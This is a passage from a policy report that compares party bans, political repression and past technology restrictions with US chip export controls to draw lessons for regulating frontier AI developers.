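The most useful lesson for regulators may be that leaving some legal channels open gives developers a reason to cooperate. A developer that is barred from releasing one model but can still sell others has a business to protect, and the executives who run that business gain influence over colleagues who would rather defy the government. An order that closed every market would remove this reason to cooperate. Still, while the socialists were moderate in public, the party's own moderates complained that the illegal socialist newspaper printed only radical views. A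 developer could likewise be careful with the products it sells and take greater risks with the models it keeps for internal use.

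## Party bans and other suppression of political movements

Bismarck's law left German socialists free to stand for parliament, but other governments have kept parties off the ballot altogether. Such bans often damage the party as an organisation, but its voters and ideas tend to move elsewhere, so the movement behind it can survive.

### Batasuna and the length of a ban

The clearest case of a ban weakening a political movement is that of Batasuna, a party in the Basque Country in northern Spain. Batasuna was the political wing of ETA, a separatist group that killed more than 800 people between 1959 and 2018. In 2003 the Spanish Supreme Court banned Batasuna under a new law against parties that support terrorism, and the party could not contest that year's local elections.

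Before the 2007 elections, Batasuna revived a decades-old party name, ANV. The courts could strike out a local list of candidates only if they could show that it was a front for Batasuna, which they judged by how many former Batasuna candidates and councillors were on it. According to Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, they struck out 133 of ANV's 246 lists. Batasuna therefore ran in about 40% of the 251 Basque municipalities. In 2011 the movement could stand everywhere again.

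Some towns thus had the ban for two electoral terms and others for one. In *Party Bans*, Arenas (2021) compared the two groups and found that the longer ban lowered later support for the party. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on political economy* (Arenas Jal, 2016), he attributes this to both fewer candidate lists and fewer votes. The effect lasted for at least two elections and extended to regional ones.

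Arenas could also measure support during the ban, because Batasuna asked its voters to cast invalid ballots and gave them unofficial ballot papers to use. Before 2003 the party received votes from about 12.5% of eligible voters, and almost nobody cast an invalid ballot. In 2003 invalid ballots jumped to 7.5%. In 2007 they stayed at about 8% where the ban still applied, while Batasuna returned to its old level where it could stand. From these differences, *Sticky votes* (Arenas 2016) estimates that the ban reduced the party's support by a third. A later estimate covering both local and provincial elections puts the loss at about 2.6 percentage points of eligible voters (*Coattail effects and turnout*, Arenas 2024).

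An invalid ballot can't elect anyone, so some of the missing third may still have liked Batasuna but seen no point in voting. The lower support after 2011 suggests that others had stopped supporting the party. Arenas found that the immediate loss in 2007 explains the lasting one. If the party had suffered because it had no councillors for the next four years, the damage should have appeared later. He thinks voters who couldn't elect Batasuna considered other parties, and some stayed with them.

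The ban also reduced Batasuna's vote in elections it was allowed to contest. Basques choose their local and provincial governments on the same day, and in 2007 Batasuna was legal in only one of the two elections in about half of the places where it normally ran. For every 100 votes it lost in the election it was banned from, it lost another 25 to 33 in the election where it was legal, mainly because some supporters stayed at home.

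Other parties gained seats without winning any more votes. Suppose four parties have 44%, 28%, 15% and 13% of the vote, and a court bans the third party. If its supporters all cast invalid ballots, the largest party's share of the valid votes rises to 52%, enough to run the council alone. Arenas found that the ban changed who held a majority in some councils in this way.

The ban also produced less violence than one might have feared. Its extension in 2007 led to a month-long spike in street violence, followed by slightly less violence than usual over the next year.

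Every municipality had the ban in 2003, so Arenas's comparison measures the effect of a longer ban relative to a shorter one. It can't show how popular the movement would have been with no ban, and the events of 2011 are a reason for caution. That February, Batasuna veterans founded Sortu, a party whose statutes explicitly rejected ETA's violence, but the authorities banned it too. Two small parties with clean records then formed a coalition, Bildu, with independents who often had links to Batasuna. A court allowed Bildu to stand, as The Irish Times' *Basque party to stand in this month's elections following Spanish court order* reports. An analysis of the results by Llera, Leonisio and colleagues (2011) describes Bildu's arrival as a great change from the elections four years earlier.

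The ban did lasting damage to the movement in some towns, but the movement came back with a formal commitment against violence, which was arguably what Spain wanted most. The ban may have contributed to that commitment, but so may many other things, and no study of vote shares can separate their effects.

### What happens to the voters and the ideas

Spanish courts spent years pursuing Batasuna's successors, and authorities in most countries seem to do a worse job of suppressing banned parties. Kao and Weigand compiled 1,357 party bans in 120 countries since 1900 for *The After Party*, a 2026 economics conference poster, and found that most were incomplete, meaning that the party could come back. They also used difference-in-differences to estimate how bans affected the banned party's faction, which includes parties with similar politics. Bans had no effect on the faction's vote share in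 mature democracies but diverted about half of its votes in autocracies, perhaps because autocrats can also suppress the similar parties.

This can be consistent with the Batasuna study, because Arenas was counting votes for one party. A former Batasuna voter who switched to another party that favoured Basque independence weakened Batasuna without weakening its faction.

Kao and Weigand's two main cases are an incomplete ban and a complete one. The incomplete ban was in Belgium, where courts in 2004 convicted organisations tied to Vlaams Blok, a Flemish nationalist party, of inciting racism. The ruling did not formally dissolve the party, but it threatened its funding and its members. Within days, the party's leaders closed it and founded Vlaams Belang with much the same people, so voters had an obvious substitute.

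In Lower Saxony, a state in northern Germany, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party disappeared after the Federal Constitutional Court banned it in 1952, but its voters remained and other parties sought their support. At the next state election, in 1955, the conservative German Party gained the office of minister-president, the head of the state government, for the only time in its history. Kao and Weigand attribute this to the ban.

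Their most surprising result is that a ban makes the banned faction more likely to be represented in government. In an invented example, a radical party has 12% of the vote, the conservatives 40% and the centre-left 48%. The conservatives refuse to work with the radical party, so the centre-left governs. After a court bans the radical party, the conservatives adopt some of its positions and gain 10 of its 12 points, while the rest of its voters stay at home. The conservatives now beat the centre-left by 50 points to 48 and take office with part of the radical party's programme.

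In this example, the ban destroyed the party but gave its ideas more power. Whether it worked depends on whether the aim was to stop the people or the policies. If the radicals were planning a coup, the ban may still have been worth it.

These are early results, and the word "ban" covers very different acts. In *The Consequences of Proscribing Political Parties in Latin America since 1990*, Kouba reports that Latin American countries have banned hundreds of parties since 1990 and argues that the practice there differs immensely from Europe's. An average over 120 countries may therefore describe most bans poorly.

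In *Prescribing democracy?*, a narrower study of Germany, Spain and Turkey, Casal Bertoa and Bourne (2017) found that banning a party of some importance makes more voters change parties between elections, leaves fewer effective competitors and changes how parties form governments. Some cases did not fit, and one explanation they suggest is that a successor organisation had replaced the banned party.

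### West Germany's Anti-Radical Decree

A government can also penalise a movement's members without acting against its parties. In 1972 West Germany introduced the Anti-Radical Decree, which kept people with links to radical organisations out of public employment. This closed many careers to them, including most teaching jobs. The decree applied to extremists of every kind, but Piotrowska, a political economist at King's College London, notes that in practice it mostly affected the far left.

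*The Consequences of Punishing Political Ideologies in Democracies* links a new dataset of the people affected to opinion surveys and election results. People who opposed the bans were more likely to support the Greens, which formed several years after the decree. Protests against the decree were more likely in counties where the authorities had barred someone, and the Greens later won a higher share of the vote there. The proposed explanation is that the bans drew local people into politics, which benefited a new party.

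The main doubt is that the counties with bans may have differed from the others to begin with. The authorities could only reject radicals who applied for public jobs, and many of those probably lived in university towns, where the Greens would have done well anyway. Researchers can't check whether Green support was already rising faster in those counties before 1972, because the party didn't exist yet. The survey result has a similar weakness, since people on the left had reasons both to dislike the decree and to like the Greens. An earlier version of the study concluded that outlawing an ideology "can fuel support for new parties" of the same camp. The current version concludes only that exclusion can sometimes backfire.

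If the explanation is right, the decree probably had its intended effect on the people it barred, who lost their careers. The political gains went to a party it had not targeted. A study of the Communist vote alone would have missed those gains.

### Zhukov's threshold

In all of these cases the government mostly used courts and personnel offices. Researchers have also studied why violent repression sometimes crushes an opposition and sometimes inflames it. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that in armed conflicts, low and moderate levels of repression increase rebel activity, and only extreme repression reduces it.

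His argument starts with civilians who mainly want to survive. The government and the rebels both need their help, and each side tries to make helping the other more dangerous. Government forces often don't know who the rebels are, so they hit many bystanders. When staying neutral doesn't protect them, some bystanders join the rebels, so moderate government violence brings the rebels recruits. But once the government kills or captures rebel supporters faster than the rebels can replace them, siding with the rebels becomes the more dangerous choice, and recruitment collapses.

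A government with better information needs less force; Zhukov calls violence "a substitute for information." If three of every four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter, the government must fire three times as many bullets to inflict equal losses.

He tested the argument on Chechnya, a region where Russia fought separatists, using records of 35,130 acts of government violence and 9,451 rebel attacks between 2000 and 2012. He related the number of government operations in a district each month to the number of rebel attacks there in the next. His main model gives these averages:

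| Government operations in a month | Rebel attacks in the next month |
|---|---|
| 0 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 18 |
| 250 | fewer than 1 |

The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. The average district had 17 operations a month, so very few observations are near 250. The model also uses a quadratic curve, which must eventually fall if its rise keeps slowing. Zhukov therefore tried a second model that allows a sudden break. In that model, the break comes at 187 operations a month, where predicted rebel attacks fall from 297 to under 20. But no district in the data had more than 64 rebel attacks in a month, so the size of the predicted drop can't be taken literally.

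Zhukov repeated the exercise for 71 countries with four datasets of armed conflict. As repression increased, rebel violence first rose and then fell in 60% to 96% of countries, depending on the dataset and the model. In 2% to 12%, it only rose. He suspects that many governments never reach the level of repression beyond which violence falls, which would explain why repression often looks counterproductive.

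Governments with many secret police agencies had lower thresholds, and those that allowed free political discussion mostly had higher ones. So the measures that let a government use less violence often make its people less free.

These findings should not be read as a rule for regulators, because Zhukov studied arrests, shelling and air strikes, and his explanation depends on civilians who fear for their lives and can't safely stay neutral. A company that buys AI models can stay neutral by using a different one. His results give no reason to think that a light audit requirement will provoke AI developers or that a severe one will make them comply. The point about information does have a peaceful parallel in Gujarat, where inspections achieved more at the plants the regulator suspected.

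### Governments choose their targets

Every study of repression must account for selection bias, because governments repress the groups they fear. Raw comparisons between banned and tolerated groups are therefore misleading, and can either overstate or understate a ban's effect.

As with the German socialists, a ban on a party that is already growing can look like a failure even if it slowed the growth. A ban imposed in a panic, when the party's support has just spiked, can look more effective than it was. Suppose a party that usually gets 8% of the vote jumps to 14% after a financial scandal. The government bans it, and its successor gets 9%. The ban appears to have reduced the movement's vote by 5 points, but most of the scandal's effect would probably have worn off anyway.

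Governments also leave alone some groups that look as extreme as the ones they ban. In *Why democracies ban extremist organisations*, Zeller points out that Germany has banned only some of the far-right organisations working against its constitution. If officials prefer targets they can easily defeat, past bans will make banning look more effective than it would be against a stronger group.

In the Basque case, the courts struck out more lists in towns where Batasuna had been weaker, in part because the party tended to run the same candidates there year after year. Arenas dealt with this by comparing changes in support instead of levels. He also used the prosecutors' rule about former candidates to isolate the part of the ban that came from the rule rather than from trends in the party's popularity. The results were similar but less precise.

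It is harder to tell whether repression caused rebel attacks in Chechnya. Zhukov gave more weight to unusual government actions, so that heavily and lightly repressed districts resembled each other in the characteristics he could measure, but he could not measure what the army knew. If Russian commanders heard that rebels were planning an offensive and sent troops first, the data would show operations followed by attacks, even if the operations had not provoked anyone.

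Parties that governments tried and failed to ban offer another comparison, since governments feared them too. Casal Bertoa and Bourne studied some of these cases. But courts' reasons for refusing a ban can make the comparison misleading. Germany's Constitutional Court declined to ban the neo-Nazi NPD in 2017 because it thought the party too weak to achieve its aims, so the NPD is a poor guide to what happens when a strong party is not banned.

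The same problem will affect any study of orders against AI developers. A government is most likely to act against a developer when the developer's newest model is alarmingly capable or when they are quarrelling in public. A very capable model attracts customers and a public quarrel attracts attention even without an order.

### Why some bans weaken their targets

Four differences between the cases probably matter most, although no study has varied them one at a time.

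The most obvious factor is how complete the ban is. Vlaams Blok could reopen under a new name, while Spanish courts barred a series of electoral lists linked to Batasuna. A frontier developer could hardly escape a ban by changing its name, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can alter it slightly and release it under another name. A regulator would then have to show that the two models are related, as Spanish courts had to show that ANV was linked to Batasuna.

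Where a banned party's supporters go depends on the alternatives available. Rival parties have a reason to move towards those voters, and AI companies would have the same reason to court a banned rival's customers. If people liked the banned model because it refused fewer requests, other developers might loosen their own restrictions to win them over. The ban would then have removed one risky product but made several others riskier. A rule that restricts the risky feature, applied to every developer, avoids this.

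If Arenas is right that voters learned about other parties during the ban, the length of a ban matters. This is perhaps the evidence that applies best to companies. If an order forces a business to replace its AI model for two weeks, the business will probably wait for the old one to return. After a year it will have rewritten its software around the new model and trained its staff to use it, and it may not go back even if a court overturns the order. The developer could also lose customers who are free to stay, as Batasuna lost votes because of the ban in elections where it was legal. For example, a defence contractor that must remove a model from its government work may find it simpler to remove it everywhere.

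The evidence on whether people see bans as legitimate is the least settled. The ban on Sortu angered many Basques who had never sympathised with ETA, because the authorities seemed to change the rules whenever the movement tried to comply. Protests against the Anti-Radical Decree may have helped the Greens. *Is Militant Democracy Effective?* (Schmotz and Gerschewski) compares West Germany, the standard example of successful bans, with Turkey, where bans are said to have helped make the country more autocratic. It argues that how courts presented a ban and how far political leaders agreed affected whether the ban calmed or divided the country.

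Many Basques thought the ban on Batasuna was unjust, but the party still lost votes because of it. Anger at a restriction helps its target only if people can act on that anger in a way that benefits the target. After the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, the company drew public support, and sympathetic consumers could subscribe, but sympathetic government contractors could not.

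## Past restrictions on technologies and industries

Governments have also restricted products, fields of research and whole industries, with results as varied as those of party bans. The five cases here include a chemical that most manufacturers gave up, a business that moved abroad and an illegal market that fragmented. The cases were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they can show how each outcome comes about but not how common it is.

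### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam insulation, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000 instead.

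DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the mid-1970s, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain why it went from opposing restrictions on CFCs to supporting them.

The United States at first acted alone when it restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s. European governments did not follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. This left them with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified some substitutes, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal. When the pressure for further rules eased in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

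In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's managers then expected strict American rules on CFCs. They preferred an international limit because it would also bind their European rivals and create a market for substitutes. They expected to sell these for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Customers could afford that, because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Few competitors could develop their own substitutes, because each one required hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

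Replacing CFCs with more expensive substitutes could appeal to producers even if they sold less. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes. Selling 40% of the old volume at five times the old price would double a company's revenue, although its costs would rise too.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the Montreal Protocol benefited large CFC producers at the expense of small ones, especially those in developing countries, because the small producers couldn't make the substitutes. The treaty therefore entrenched the industry's leading firms even though it nearly eliminated their main product.

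Some of DuPont's plans did not work out. Electronics manufacturers found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them, and Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs and set limits on some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe describe what DuPont expected to earn but give no figures for what it earned. DuPont explained its actions by saying it had followed the science. That explanation fits the 1988 announcement, which came within a week of a major scientific report, better than the 1986 change of position, which came when scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole.

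### Embryonic stem cells

Unlike DuPont, which could make a different chemical, a scientist whose field loses its funding may have nothing else to switch to. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and researchers usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to existing lines, which are populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study new lines with non-federal money.

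Furman, Murray and Stern used citations to measure the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They identified the core papers on embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted the later American and foreign papers that cited them. For a difference-in-differences comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a breakthrough of the same period that the policy did not affect.

Furman and colleagues found that after the policy, American stem-cell research was 35% to 40% below the level they would have expected without it. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere did not. Papers with foreign co-authors were also less affected than purely American ones. After interviewing scientists, they concluded that elite universities had found other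 funding and that some researchers had continued by working with colleagues in countries with looser rules.

*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, went further and argued that the policy had increased worldwide funding for the research by spurring state governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for it. The citation study can't settle whether this is true because it counts papers rather than funding.

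The estimate of 35% to 40% may also be too high. If foreign laboratories took over work that American ones gave up, the gap between the two grew by more than the American loss, as in the earlier example of data centres that move between regions. Even so, the difference between elite and other universities is informative, because the same rule applied to both. Universities seem to have been able to carry on only if they could raise enough money elsewhere.

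### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to guess a number, and the winner receives new bitcoins. A machine earns the same wherever it is, so miners look for cheap electricity. The University of Cambridge estimated that China had about 46% of the world's mining power in April 2021 and the United States about 17%. That June the Chinese government banned mining.

The American share of Bitcoin mining had risen to 37.8% by January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* gives the next-largest shares outside China as 13.2% for Kazakhstan, 6.5% for Canada and 4.7% for Russia.

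Part of that American gain would have occurred without any new machines in the United States. If the world has 100 units of mining power and China's 46 disappear, the American 17 become 31% of what is left. But China was back at 21.1% by January. If mining everywhere outside China had stayed the same, the United States would then have had about 25%. Its actual share was much higher, so a good deal of mining seems to have moved there.

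Forkast reports that China's measured mining power was zero in July and August 2021, then partly recovered in September, jumping to 30.47 exahashes per second. (An exahash is a billion billion guesses.) The Cambridge researchers attributed this to covert mining. Miners could hardly have set up that much equipment in a month, so many had probably kept mining and hidden their location.

All of these figures are uncertain because they come from four mining pools, groups in which miners combine their computing power and share the winnings, and a miner can disguise the location of an internet connection. China's true share was therefore probably above zero that summer, and might have been above 21% in January. The ban clearly moved a large part of the industry abroad, but nobody outside the industry knows how much stayed in China.

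### The streaming site kino.to

In 2011 kino.to was the main site in Germany for watching films and television without paying the copyright owners. Less than 1% of its at least 1.3 million links led to storage services it owned, and the rest led to files on outside services. Police seized the site on 8 June, and courts later sent six of its managers to prison.

*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) studied the web browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom throughout 2011. Almost nobody in France, Italy or the United Kingdom used kino.to, so those countries served as the comparison group.

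Before the raid, kino.to received 79% of German visits to unlicensed streaming sites. Afterwards, its users' visits to such sites fell by 27%, far less than if they had given up piracy. The average fall across the whole German sample was 4.5%, which understates the initial effect because only one person in six had used kino.to. Total visits dropped sharply after the raid, began to rise after the fifth week, and had almost returned to their old level by the end of the year. Aguiar and colleagues found no overall increase in visits to cinema websites, legal streaming services or Amazon's pages for DVDs.

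Publicity about the raid may have created some new pirates. Among Germans who had never visited kino.to, those who read a news article about the closure increased their visits to unlicensed sites by about 35% compared with those who didn't. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named other sites or said viewers had no reason to fear prosecution. But only 100 people were in this group, and people who click on such articles may already have been looking for somewhere to watch free films.

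The market also became less concentrated. In the six months after the raid, a rival called movie2k.to took about a third of the visits, a new site called kinoX.to took another third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Before the raid, kino.to's share alone put the concentration index at 6,241 or more. Afterward the index fell to about 2,290, assuming the 17 smaller sites were equal in size.

This happened because the raid removed a list of links but left the films online. A competitor could offer a similar list within days, and viewers could switch in seconds. Users who already knew another site increased their visits to alternative sites more than those who had relied on kino.to alone. Aguiar and colleagues warn that the next round of enforcement could cost more and achieve less, at least in the short run, because the police would have to close several sites to have the same effect.

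### American brewing under Prohibition

Many American states and counties banned alcohol between 1914 and 1918. A national ban on brewing beer followed in December 1918, and Prohibition lasted until 1933. Hernández (2016), in *Adaptation and Survival in the Brewing Industry during Prohibition*, a draft paper, followed about 1,300 breweries through these years and gives the following totals:

| Year | Breweries |
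|---|---|
| 1905 | 1,847 |
| 1918 | 1,091 |
| 1923 | 561 |
| 1933 | 517 |

Nearly half of the breweries closed within five years of the national ban, too suddenly for anything else to have been the main cause. But the number had already been falling by about 4% a year since 1905. At that rate, about 590 would have been left in 1933 even without the ban. Local bans and the growth of big companies account for some of the earlier fall. According to an Ohio State University history of the industry, railways and refrigeration had already allowed some brewers to become very large. After repeal, some breweries reopened and new ones started, and by 1935 the country had more than 660. Prohibition may therefore have mostly brought forward a consolidation that was already under way.

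Under Prohibition, breweries survived by making other products with the equipment they had. By 1923, 58% of the surviving breweries made cereal beverages (beers with almost no alcohol), 35% made soft drinks, and only 5% were idle. Bottling lines worked as well for soda as for beer, and beer refrigerators could be used to make ice cream.

Hernández studied whether losing some customers early helped breweries survive nationwide prohibition. Some breweries were in places that still allowed alcohol but near counties that had banned it, so they lost part of their market before 1919, while others lost very little. Among breweries that could ship their beer because they bottled it, those with an average early loss were 5 or 6 percentage points more likely to survive from 1914 to 1933 (the draft gives both figures). About half of the bottling breweries survived.

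Higher survival means that some breweries must have adapted to the early bans. If the bans had only killed off weak breweries sooner, the number that lasted the whole period would not have changed, because the weak ones would have failed in 1919 anyway. Purchase records support this, since breweries with larger early losses were less likely to buy beer equipment and more likely to buy soda equipment. As one would expect, early bans elsewhere made no difference to breweries that didn't bottle their beer, because they sold it locally. The survival result is suggestive at best, because it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

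Newcomers who were better at hiding, rather than the old breweries, came to dominate illegal sales. The old breweries' locations were well known, and in 1921 alone the authorities seized 125 producers of cereal beverages for breaking the law. People made most of the country's alcoholic beer at home.

### What decides whether an activity stops, moves or splits

Here are the five cases, followed by the training of frontier AI models and the use of models that developers have already released:

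| Activity | Capital needed | Mobility | Visibility | Substitutes | Countries taking part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making CFCs | High | Low | High | New chemicals at higher prices | Nearly all, eventually | Mostly stopped |
| Stem-cell research | Moderate | Moderate, through foreign partners | High | Private and state funding | One | Slowed, then recovered |
| Bitcoin mining | Moderate | High | Low if miners hide | Mining abroad | One | Moved, partly hidden |
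| Unlicensed streaming | Low | High | High for sites, low for viewers | Other sites | One | Recovered and split |
| Brewing | High for companies, low at home | Low | High for companies, low at home | Soft drinks, home brewing | One | Fewer, changed companies |
| Frontier AI training | Very high | Moderate | High for buildings, low for their use | Selling existing models | A few would be enough | |
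| Using released models | Low | Very high | Low | Hundreds of other models | Nearly all needed | |

Five cases can't show which feature matters most, because almost everything differs between them. Comparisons within a case are more helpful. The same companies made the same CFCs throughout, but production shifted to other countries when America acted alone and mostly ended when most of the world acted together. This is the best evidence here that the number of participating countries matters, although the ozone hole and the promise of profitable substitutes also affected the companies' decisions.

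Prohibition covered both breweries and people who made alcohol at home, but only the breweries mostly obeyed it. A brewery was large, expensive and easy to find, so an owner who broke the law was likely to be caught and had a lot to lose.

A legal substitute can help a restriction work by letting producers obey the law and stay in business, as it did for DuPont and the surviving brewers. But closing one supplier achieves very little when users can get the forbidden product elsewhere, as German viewers could.

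### Frontier training

Training a frontier model requires more capital than any of the five activities, and a government could identify every company that does it. Bootleggers could start with a still or a vat, but nobody could secretly assemble enough chips in a basement to train a frontier model. A ban would therefore be unlikely to create a large illegal industry at the same level of capability.

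Frontier AI training is harder to move than Bitcoin mining. A mining machine works alone and needs little besides power, while frontier training links many thousands of chips by very fast connections, usually in purpose-built data centres. Building such a site abroad would take a developer a year or more, but a developer that already had a suitable one in another country could send its files there and start almost at once. How fast a national restriction pushed training abroad would therefore depend largely on how much spare capacity existed in other countries.

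To stop domestic developers from avoiding its rule by training abroad, a government could require them to get permission wherever they train. The rule would still leave foreign rivals unrestricted, as the American restrictions on CFCs did in the 1970s.

The Chinese miners hid their locations. An AI developer would find it easier to hide what its chips are used for than where they are, because outsiders can see a large data centre but not the computation inside it (see the discussion of enforcement).

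The biggest difference from CFCs is that DuPont gave up a product that made it little money and expected to sell a more profitable one, whereas a pause in training would make frontier developers give up the work their growth depends on. They could still sell the use of existing models, which run on the same chips that train new ones. Breweries similarly sold soft drinks during Prohibition, but the market for running AI models is already enormous. A company that could keep this business would have more reason to accept a pause than most brewers had to accept Prohibition, though its position would weaken quickly if competitors elsewhere kept training.

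A developer might also be in DuPont's position if it had a safety technique that its rivals lacked and a law required everyone to use it. Maxwell and Briscoe describe alliances between environmentalists and companies that expect to profit as coalitions of "the green and the greedy" and advise regulators to look for them. Such an alliance can get a useful rule passed, but the company also has a motive to raise its rivals' costs.

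Conditions on public research funding, like those in the stem-cell case, would hardly affect frontier developers, which raise their money privately. The conditions would mainly affect university laboratories, particularly those without rich donors or partners abroad. If these laboratories do much of the independent checking of commercial models, the conditions could leave developers less closely watched.

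An agreement to restrict frontier training would need fewer countries than the Montreal Protocol did, because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. It still wouldn't be easy to reach, because those two countries are rivals. In the CFC negotiations, the leading American and European producers came to see that they could all profit from the same treaty. No such shared interest is yet apparent in AI. Without an agreement, a government can try to limit training abroad by withholding the inputs needed for it, as the United States has done with its chip export controls.

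### Models already released

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the model becomes harder to restrict. Anyone can copy the files to another country in hours. Small models run on a laptop and the largest on a few servers, and inspectors can see little of what private users do. Hundreds of other models are available as replacements. A restriction on one model would face the same conditions that defeated the raid on kino.to, and a block in a single country, such as Italy's 2023 order on ChatGPT, leaves users other services to try.

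Most people get open-weight models from a few large hosting sites, so a government might try to close one. The German experience suggests that users and files would then spread to smaller sites. This could make dangerous models harder to remove, because a large, legal site will usually take one down when the authorities ask, and some of the smaller sites might not. People could also learn from press coverage that a banned model exists and where to find it, though the evidence for this effect in Germany comes from very few people.

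The comparison with pirated films is limited because studios kept making new films for Kino.to's successors to add. If governments stopped the training of new frontier models, or only their release, the files already in circulation would gradually fall behind the best closed models. People could still improve those files with further training, but more slowly than a developer with a large data centre could train replacements.

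A ban on using a released model would also have some effect. Banks, hospitals and other large organisations are as visible as the old breweries, and most would comply, while many individuals would carry on as home brewers did. Whether that is enough depends on the danger. A ban that only large organisations obey would prevent most of the harm from an unreliable model making decisions about loans or medical treatment, but it would do very little to stop one person from using the model to help build a weapon. To prevent that, the government would have needed to act before the developer released the files.

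## Chip export controls and China's AI developers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls affect DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, among others, and no other restriction has bound a whole group of frontier developers for so long. The controls have probably weakened these companies by limiting their computing power, but it is much less clear how much they have held back the companies' best models.

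### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It has mostly tightened them, with some reversals:

| Date | What the US government did | What Chinese developers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the most advanced chips and the machines that make them | Versions that Nvidia modified for China, such as the H800 |
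| October 2023 | Extended the rules to those versions and to Chinese companies' purchases abroad | The much weaker H20, and rented chips in other countries |
| April to August 2025 | Blocked the H20, then allowed it again | The H20 after the reversal, and rented chips |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200, a stronger chip | Limited numbers of H200s, and rented chips |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Licensed or weaker chips, and small amounts of rented computing |

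The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling it to China. Nvidia could send at most half as many as it sold to American customers, an outside laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government took a 25% tariff.

Few sales to China followed. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s there. By 11 May BIS had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, about a quarter of the number requested. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports" of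 H200s.

By then Beijing was limiting H200 sales too. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that Chinese officials might let in fewer than 200,000. It also quotes two unnamed people who said about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia's reported sales look too small for that many chips. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to October, which Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts at 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% the quarter before. Sales over the two quarters total at most about $3.5 billion, or less than $6,000 per chip if 600,000 were sold. CNA's figures imply that a server with eight H200s cost around $300,000 in China a year earlier. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or the estimate of the stockpile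 is too high.

In mid-November Nvidia stopped the shipments altogether, without explaining why.

### Renting chips abroad

The November 2026 rule was a response to Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres abroad because they could not buy them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips. Renting abroad was easier than the move that Bitcoin miners made after China's ban, because the AI developers could stay in China.

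BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS now claims that renting this capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

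Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

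Because the limit applies to a single site or to linked sites, a Chinese company may still be able to rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. The company could use those chips to answer customers' questions but could not easily use them together to train one large model. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

In the same rule, BIS removed a separate export classification for model parameters, although the government had used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

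### How a chip shortage affects a developer

A developer needs chips to run experiments, train models, and serve users. Suppose one has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for its users and 40,000 for research, and an export rule leaves it with 70,000. If it keeps all its users, only 10,000 chips remain for research, so a 30% loss of chips cuts research by 75%. If it protects research instead, it must turn away half its users and earns less money for the next model. Comparing the best Chinese and American models might reveal the effect of the lost research but would miss most of the damage from losing users.

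Slow links between chips cause a further problem, because expensive processors sit idle during training while they wait for data.

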